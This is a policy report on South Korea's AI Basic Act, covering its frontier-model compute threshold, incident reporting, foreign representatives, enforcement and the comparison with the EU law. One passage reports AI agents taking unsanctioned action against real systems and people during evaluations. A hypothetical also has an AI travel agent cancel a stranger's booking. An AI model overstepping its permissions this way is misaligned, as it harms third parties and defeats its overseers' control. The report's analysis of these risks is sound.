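Parameters are the numbers in a model that training adjusts, and tokens are the words or pieces of words it learns from. For each token, training takes about two operations per parameter to make a prediction and about four more to work out how to improve it. A model with 1 trillion parameters, trained on 17 trillion tokens, would need about 6 × 10¹² × 1.7 × 10¹³ = 1.02 × 10²⁶ operations, just enough to reach the computing threshold. Many recent models use only some of their parameters for each token, and only those count in this calculation.

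Some American models are well above the threshold. Park quotes March 2026 estimates by the research group Epoch AI that put xAI's Grok 4 at 5 × 10²⁶ operations and OpenAI's GPT-4.5 at 3.8 × 10²⁶, but calls such figures speculative. Developers have released newer models since then, and more models have probably passed the threshold.

A model that passes this test is not necessarily covered by Article 32, because the other two tests require judgment. A model that was state of the art when it came out may no longer be so two years later. The ministry does not seem to have publicly named any model that meets all three tests, and no developer seems to have announced a report under Article 32 by December 2026. Some may have reported without announcing it, since developers must send their results to the science minister but Article 32 does not require anyone to publish them.

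### What their developers must do

A developer must identify, assess and reduce risks throughout the system's life, and set up a way to monitor and respond to safety incidents. It must submit the results to the minister. The ministry specifies the methods in a notice and a guideline. The law firm Baker Botts described a draft of the notice.

In practice, according to Eichen, the developer looks for risks such as security weaknesses, bias and potential misuse, using research, past incidents and red-team testing, in which people deliberately try to make the system misbehave. A group independent of the development, business and marketing teams assesses how likely and how serious each risk is, and the developer updates the assessment every quarter. After acting on a risk, the developer has to repeat the assessment to check that the measures worked.

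The deadlines are fairly short:

| Event | Deadline |
|---|---|
| The developer learns of a safety incident | Report to the ministry within 24 hours, followed by an initial response report within seven days and a resolution report within 15 |
| The developer determines that a system meets the three tests | Submit documents on its safety measures within three months |
| A modification increases the risk, or new risks come to light | Submit further documents within one month |

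These duties fall on the company that trained the model. Another company can become responsible if it changes the model substantially, for example by training it further in a way that alters its risks or by building it into a high-impact system.

Safety incidents include harmful or illegal output, leaks of personal information, major malfunctions, loss of control, and physical or social harm. If this list is read broadly, a chatbot with hundreds of millions of users may have an incident every day, and its developer can hardly report each one to the ministry separately. The developer is supposed to define its own criteria for what counts as an incident, but it cannot be sure that the ministry will agree with them. Park also finds the guideline's obligations broad and ambiguous, and wants the ministry to clarify them.

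There is good reason to monitor a system before release as well as after. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) describes reports from July 2026 of AI agents taking unsanctioned action against real systems and people during tests. The UK's AI Security Institute recorded nineteen such events in ten evaluation runs. Article 32 covers the whole life of a system, so it could apply to tests like these. But the Act applies to conduct abroad only if it affects the South Korean market or users, and many tests would not.

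### Whether training compute measures danger

The main objection to Article 32 is that training compute is a poor measure of risk. Park points out that a model's abilities now also depend heavily on how much computation it uses while working on a task, especially if it reasons at length or acts as an agent. Two companies could use the same model and create very different risks, depending on how long they let it work and which tools they give it. ITIF also considers compute thresholds blunt.

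The threshold still has practical advantages. A developer can calculate its training compute before anyone knows what the model can do, and outsiders can estimate it roughly. The threshold also spares small firms, which cannot afford training on this scale. California's frontier AI law, SB 53, uses the same figure, so developers can apply one calculation in both places. Schwab and colleagues give a more basic reason to regulate models as well as their uses. A model acquires its dangerous capabilities in training, and every product built on it inherits them, though they may not be visible in any single product.

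Compute therefore seems reasonable as a first filter for deciding which models deserve a closer look, but the Decree uses it as a strict minimum. A system must meet all three criteria, so the two based on judgment can only remove models from the class. A smaller model that was unusually good at breaking into computer systems would fall outside Article 32 however dangerous it was. The Decree could address this by letting the ministry add a model below the threshold if testing showed serious risks.

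A bill that Kim Sung-won and nine other lawmakers introduced on 3 August 2026 would similarly let the state designate and manage AI models that could seriously threaten national security or public safety, according to Ahn Se-jun. The sponsors argue that powerful models have made such threats real, and that the Act lacks adequate safety management for high-risk models and a proper response to cyber threats. Kim's position has changed since 2024, when Kim's AI bill contained the "allow first, regulate later" clause.

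A separate bill, which Kim Hyun and eleven colleagues introduced on 25 June, addresses the risks of AI agents more directly. It would require companies to decide in advance what an agent may do and to manage the risks of connecting it to outside systems, whatever the size of the model.

Kim Sung-won's bill may overlap with other plans. On 6 November the Presidential Council decided that the government should generally amend the Act and other existing laws before writing new ones, but should prepare separate legislation for defence and security, which the Act does not cover (Kim Dong-won, 2026, *AI 입법, 기존 법률 개정 우선*). A commercial model that could help someone attack a power grid might fall under either approach. To designate models by their danger, the government would also have to test them itself or rely on others' results, and it might need foreign developers' cooperation to do either before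 release.

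## Foreign companies, enforcement and the comparison with the EU AI Act

Article 4 extends the Act to conduct abroad that affects the South Korean market or users, as Shin & Kim explain. A foreign chatbot offered to people in Seoul therefore needs the same notices and labels as a domestic one. But the ministry cannot easily question or fine a company with no address in the country. To address this, Article 36 requires large foreign AI businesses without a South Korean address or office to appoint a domestic representative, a person or firm that deals with the government for them.

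### When a foreign company needs a representative

Article 29 of the Enforcement Decree sets the thresholds, and a company needs a representative if it meets any of them:

- total revenue of at least 1 trillion won (about 660 million dollars) in the previous year;
- revenue from AI services of at least 10 billion won (about 6.6 million dollars) in the previous year;
- an average of at least 1 million daily users in South Korea over the last three months of the previous year.

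The US International Trade Administration's *South Korea AI Basic Act* adds a fourth trigger, a fine for disobeying a ministry order to suspend or correct something. Cooley lists only the first three. The fourth would also cover smaller companies that had already disobeyed the ministry once.

Accounts also differ on the second threshold. The Asia Business Daily counts only AI revenue earned in South Korea, while Cooley and the American agency do not specify where a company must earn it. Suppose an imaginary Canadian company, Larch, sells only a chatbot. In 2026 it earns 300 billion won worldwide, including 6 billion won in South Korea, and averages 400,000 daily users there from October to December. Larch is below the thresholds for total revenue and users. Its AI revenue is thirty times the threshold if worldwide sales count, but below it if only South Korean sales do. The narrower reading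 seems more sensible, since otherwise a foreign AI company with a few South Korean customers might need a representative.

Whether a company meets the user threshold depends on when in the year it has its users. If Larch had 2 million daily users in March but only 400,000 by October, the March figure would not count. If the surge came in autumn instead, Larch would need a representative the next year. Either way, it has to comply with the rest of the Act.

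The representative has three tasks: submitting the results of safety work on very large models, asking the ministry to confirm whether a system is high-impact, and supporting the measures that high-impact systems require. None of these involves the notices and labels that are a chatbot company's main duties. If Larch's model is below the computing threshold and its chatbot is not high-impact, its representative may have little to do beyond answering the ministry's letters.

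Under the draft rules of September 2025, a foreign company can appoint a company or law firm as its local representative, according to the Asia Business Daily's *OpenAI and Google Must Appoint Local Representatives*. *South Korea Trends and Developments* (Ko, Kim and colleagues, 2025) explains that the Act treats the representative's violations as the foreign company's own, so Larch could not escape a penalty by blaming its law firm for a missed report.

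The Asia Business Daily reported that only Google and OpenAI met the criteria at the time. That number seems low, because the draft rules counted revenue at a company's headquarters and many foreign technology firms earn more than 1 trillion won. The ministry may have left out companies that already had an office in South Korea. No company seems to have publicly named a representative appointed under the Act.

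### From a complaint to a fine

If a user in Busan complains that pictures downloaded from Larch's chatbot have no label, the ministry can investigate under Article 40. It can also investigate after a report, or when it discovers or suspects a violation itself. The draft rules let it skip the investigation if it already has enough evidence or the complaint is unjustified. If it finds a violation, it can order Larch to correct the problem or stop the conduct. Larch faces a fine of up to 30 million won under Article 43 only if it disobeys the order.

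According to Shin & Kim, the ministry can impose a fine directly for failing to give advance notice, but must first issue an order when the breach is failing to label output. This distinction is easy to miss in short summaries of the law. Cooley, for example, lists "failing to notify users about the use of AI" among the finable breaches, which a reader could take to include failing to label output.

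| Breach | Consequence |
|---|---|
| No advance notice of high-impact or generative AI | Fine |
| No domestic representative when one is required | Fine |
| No label on generative output or a deepfake | Order, then a fine if the company disobeys |
| Neglect of safety duties for the largest models | Order, then a fine if the company disobeys |
| Neglect of the five high-impact measures | Order, then a fine if the company disobeys |

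Two guides from the legal publisher Chambers support parts of this table. *Doing Business In* (2026) confirms that companies face no immediate fine for breaking the high-impact rules, and *Fintech 2026* (2026) gives 30 million won as the maximum fine for not appointing a representative. Cooley also lists refusing a government inspection as a finable breach, but the other firms' accounts do not support this.

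Somewhat oddly, a company that forgets to put a notice in its terms of use can be fined at once, while a company that releases unlabelled deepfakes gets a chance to fix the problem first. One defence is that anyone can check whether a notice exists, whereas labelling often depends on judgments about how realistic a picture is. This defence works less well for high-impact AI, because a company's failure to write any risk management plan at all doesn't involve a difficult judgment.

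For a large company, an order to stop could matter much more than the fine. If Larch had to withdraw from South Korea, it would lose 6 billion won a year, 200 times the maximum fine. But the Act's penalty for ignoring the order is the same fine, so the threat works best against companies with staff, customers or a reputation to protect in the country.

The separate criminal penalty in Article 42 applies to people who leak or misuse secrets they learned through work for the Presidential Council, not to companies that neglect their duties under Articles 31 to 36.

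### A first year mostly without fines

The ministry is not using most of these powers yet. It announced in September 2025 that it would withhold fines for at least a year. In October the trade group CCIA asked for an enforcement moratorium of at least six months, and preferably a year, because companies would have little time to train staff and change products after the final rules came out. The ministry eventually deferred most investigations as well as fines, which gave CCIA much of what it wanted.

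The duties have applied since 22 January 2026, so the grace period could end on 22 January 2027 at the earliest. The ministry promised a minimum length but did not commit to an end date.

Digital Today's *South Korea to enforce AI Framework Act requiring watermarking of AI-generated content* describes the exceptions for serious harm as deaths, human rights violations and damage to the nation. Human rights violations could be a fairly broad category. A hiring tool that rejected women because of their sex would violate their rights without injuring anyone, and the ministry could reasonably investigate it. A missing label on a cartoon clearly would not qualify as serious harm.

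Companies have welcomed the approach. In October 2026, Amazon's cloud business, AWS, called the Act a useful reference for regulators elsewhere (Sim Jae-min, *AWS "한국 AI 기본법, 글로벌 규제의 참고 사례"*, 2026). The report credits South Korea with spending the first year on guidance rather than punishment. AWS sells AI services and has an interest in light enforcement, so its praise is weak evidence that the approach protects the public. But a first year of guidance is easy to defend because the final Decree came out so late.

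### When an AI agent causes harm

Even full enforcement would not compensate people harmed by AI systems, because the government collects the fines and the Act contains little about who should pay victims.

This matters more as companies sell AI agents, which carry out tasks instead of only answering questions. If an AI travel agent cancels a stranger's hotel booking while rearranging a customer's trip, the fault might lie with the developer of the model, the company that connected it to the booking system, or the customer who gave a careless instruction. Jeong Jun-hwa of the National Assembly Research Service, which advises lawmakers, discussed this problem at the Seoul seminar in November 2026. Kim Dong-won reported that Jeong said the Act does not adequately divide responsibility between developers and operators or provide for compensation.

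Jeong wanted companies to keep records that would let investigators reconstruct an accident. An agent takes many steps in a short time, and it can be hard to tell which one went wrong. A model might also work properly when its developer supplies it but become faulty after later training or an update. Human approval helps only if it comes at the right moment. If someone checks the travel program's work at the end, the stranger has already lost the room, but a program that asks permission for every click saves little time. Jeong suggested deciding in advance which actions need approval.

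Kim Hyun's bill of June 2026 is similar, and would make companies set an agent's permissions beforehand. The travel company might let its program search for rooms freely but require approval before it cancels a booking. Another bill, introduced by Chae Hyun-il and eleven colleagues on 21 July, would require public bodies to review the security of AI before using it, control its access to their systems and prevent data leaks, according to Ahn Se-jun. Both bills are mainly meant to prevent harm, but clear permissions could also help the stranger in court, because a company that had ignored its own limits would find it harder to deny fault.

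Lawmakers have considered broader rules before. A February 2023 bill on AI liability, translated by Digital Policy Alert, included rights to an explanation and to object, liability principles for high-risk AI, and a committee to mediate disputes. The later merger of bills dropped similar rights for users, and the Act has no mediation committee.

The government is now dealing with compensation in one of its own projects, "AI for All", a state-backed service that consortia led by SK Telecom, Kakao and KT were due to launch in December 2026. In October the opposition lawmaker Kim Jang-gyeom asked who would pay if the service gave someone wrong advice about claiming the basic pension, given that several companies and models might have produced the answer. Seo Hyo-bin reported in *정부, '모두의 AI' 피해 책임 '이용약관'에 명시 추진* (2026) that the ministry planned to require the companies, through the terms of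 use, to receive and investigate complaints and handle compensation. It was also considering giving users access to the records they would need to prove harm.

Such terms would help the pensioner, but the stranger with the cancelled booking has no contract with anyone involved. General compensation law and insurance may cover that case, and Jeong wanted lawmakers to work out how they fit with the Act. When an automated decision significantly affects someone, the Personal Information Protection Act gives them the right to object and to request an explanation, according to Ko and colleagues. A rejected job applicant may therefore get more help from privacy law than from the AI Basic Act.

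### Plans to revise the Act

In the current Assembly's first 29 months or so, up to 19 October 2026, lawmakers introduced 477 bills mentioning AI, compared with 170 in the previous Assembly's four years. The Presidential Council responded on 6 November with a framework for all ministries. It favours amending existing laws over writing new ones, and clarifying companies' existing duties over adding more. Kim Dong-won reports that the government may still write separate laws where industry needs them quickly, as with AI data centres, and that it should legislate promptly if misuse of AI endangers people's lives or rights and existing laws cannot deal with it.

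The Council's full-time vice-chair, Ha Jung-woo, said the aim was to make the law predictable for companies and reassuring for citizens, according to Jo Byeo-ri's report *AI기본법 중심으로 부처별 입법 일관성 강화* (2026). These aims can conflict, as they do over whether employers should owe duties to job applicants. On 16 November the government said it would revise the Act to support business innovation, so it may consider companies' complaints first.

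In October the Federation of Korean Industries, a lobby for large businesses, proposed 19 changes. Park Dong-hae reported in *사내용 AI까지 규제?* (2026) that businesses wanted relief from rules that treat AI used only inside a company like AI services for outside customers. An exemption in the Act would be safer for these companies than the one in the ministry's guideline. But it could also make permanent the gap that worries Kang Ji-won, which concerns banks that build their own loan-screening systems. Exempting only internal uses that do not affect outsiders, such as summarising meetings, would give companies some relief without that risk.

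The amendment that did pass in October was a promotional measure requiring organizations that build AI training data with government money to share that data through the state's AI Hub, as Lee Kyung-tae reported in *과기부, AI기본법 개정안 통과* (2026).

More ambitious proposals are further from becoming law. On 25 November Yoon Hye-sun, a law professor at Hanyang University, proposed graded licences for AI researchers and developers, and identifiers for autonomous AI that would work like car number plates. According to Jeong Hyun-jung's *연구개발자엔 면허증, AI엔 번호판* (2026), Yoon argued that checks before release cannot alone deal with the risks of autonomous action. In the travel example, an identifier could at least let the hotel find out whose agent had cancelled the booking. Licensing would be much harder to enforce, especially against people who download a model and modify it at home.

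### How the Act differs from the EU's law

The EU AI Act regulates more kinds of conduct than South Korea's Act and gives duties to more of the businesses involved. The table draws on the Future of Privacy Forum's *Comparison of Key Aspects of the South Korea AI Framework Act* and adds the EU's 2026 changes.

| | South Korea | EU |
|---|---|---|
| Banned practices | None | Eight in the original law, including social scoring and emotion recognition at work; AI that makes non-consensual sexual images or child abuse material added in 2026 |
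| Categories | High-impact AI, generative AI and the largest models | Prohibited, high, limited and minimal risk, with separate rules for general-purpose models |
| Regulated businesses | Development and utilization operators | Providers, importers, distributors and deployers |
| Labelling | Duties on AI business operators | Providers make output identifiable; deployers disclose deepfakes and some text on public matters |
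| General-purpose models | Safety duties for the largest only | Documentation for general-purpose models, and more duties for those with systemic risk |
| Impact assessment | Duty to make an effort | Required of some deployers of high-risk AI |
| Main enforcer | Science ministry | EU AI Office and national authorities |
| Maximum fine | 30 million won | 1 to 7 percent of worldwide turnover, depending on the breach |

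South Korea's AI Basic Act bans none of the practices on the EU's list, though privacy or criminal law may forbid some of them. A company that wants to sell software for reading workers' emotions, for example, has to assess whether the software is high-impact. Because the ministry focuses on full automation, the company may be able to conclude that it is not.

The EU's division of labelling duties would solve part of the film problem described earlier. A producer that uses AI to make an actor look younger could count as a deployer under the EU Act and so have its own duty to disclose a deepfake. The Act would still not cover everyone who makes a deepfake, because its definition of a deployer excludes people who use AI for personal, non-professional purposes.

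The EU presumes that an AI model poses systemic risk if it was trained with more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the South Korean threshold. A model trained with 5 × 10²⁵ operations would therefore normally have extra safety duties in the EU but none under Article 32 of the South Korean act. The European Commission can also designate a model below the EU threshold as a systemic risk.

The contrast in fines is even larger. A company with 1 trillion won in annual revenue could be fined at most 30 million won, or 0.003 percent of revenue, for disobeying a South Korean order to label its output. The EU's ceiling for a labelling breach is 3 percent, which would be 30 billion won, a thousand times as much. Regulators often impose less than the maximum. A company this size might find the South Korean fine cheaper than compliance, though a stop order or bad publicity could make compliance the cheaper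 choice.

For very small firms, South Korea's maximum fine can be higher than the EU's. The EU caps a small company's fine at a percentage of turnover or a fixed sum, whichever is lower. A start-up with revenue of 500 million won could be fined at most 15 million won for a labelling breach in the EU, half the South Korean maximum. South Korea's flat ceiling therefore does little to deter the companies with the most users, though it is a more serious threat to a new business.

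### Second to pass, first in force

South Korea was the second jurisdiction to enact a comprehensive AI law, as Kyoungjin Choi, a law professor at Gachon University, writes in *Analyzing South Korea's Framework Act on the Development of AI*. The EU's law entered into force in August 2024, almost five months before the Assembly's vote. But the EU is applying its law in stages, and in 2026 it postponed some of those stages through the Digital Omnibus amendment. Lee Na-yeon and Nam Hyuk-woo give the new dates in *EU AI법 집행 본격화* (2026).

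| Date | What starts to apply |
|---|---|
| February 2025 | EU bans |
| August 2025 | EU duties for general-purpose models |
| 22 January 2026 | South Korea's Act |
| 2 August 2026 | EU transparency duties and enforcement powers over general-purpose models |
| 2 December 2026 | EU ban on AI for non-consensual sexual images and child abuse material; machine-readable marks for systems already on the market |
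| 2 December 2027 | EU rules for stand-alone high-risk AI, such as hiring and credit-scoring systems |
| 2 August 2028 | EU rules for high-risk AI built into products, such as medical devices |

This is why the South Korean government could describe its law in January 2026 as the world's first fully comprehensive legal framework for AI (PYMNTS, 2026, citing Reuters). Duties for hiring tools began almost two years earlier in South Korea than in the EU. This lead matters less in practice because the ministry thinks very few systems are high-impact. For chatbots and image generators, the EU may have overtaken South Korea. European authorities have been able to fine companies that break the transparency rules since August 2026, while South Korea's grace period continues.

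Choi told Lee and Nam that the new European rules would have little immediate effect on South Korean companies, which had been thinking about the same issues for years. But Choi expected that the government might borrow the EU's more detailed standards when it amends the provisions on deepfakes and high-impact AI. Whatever the Assembly decides, a South Korean company that sells a hiring tool in both Seoul and Paris will have to meet the EU's high-risk rules from December 2027.
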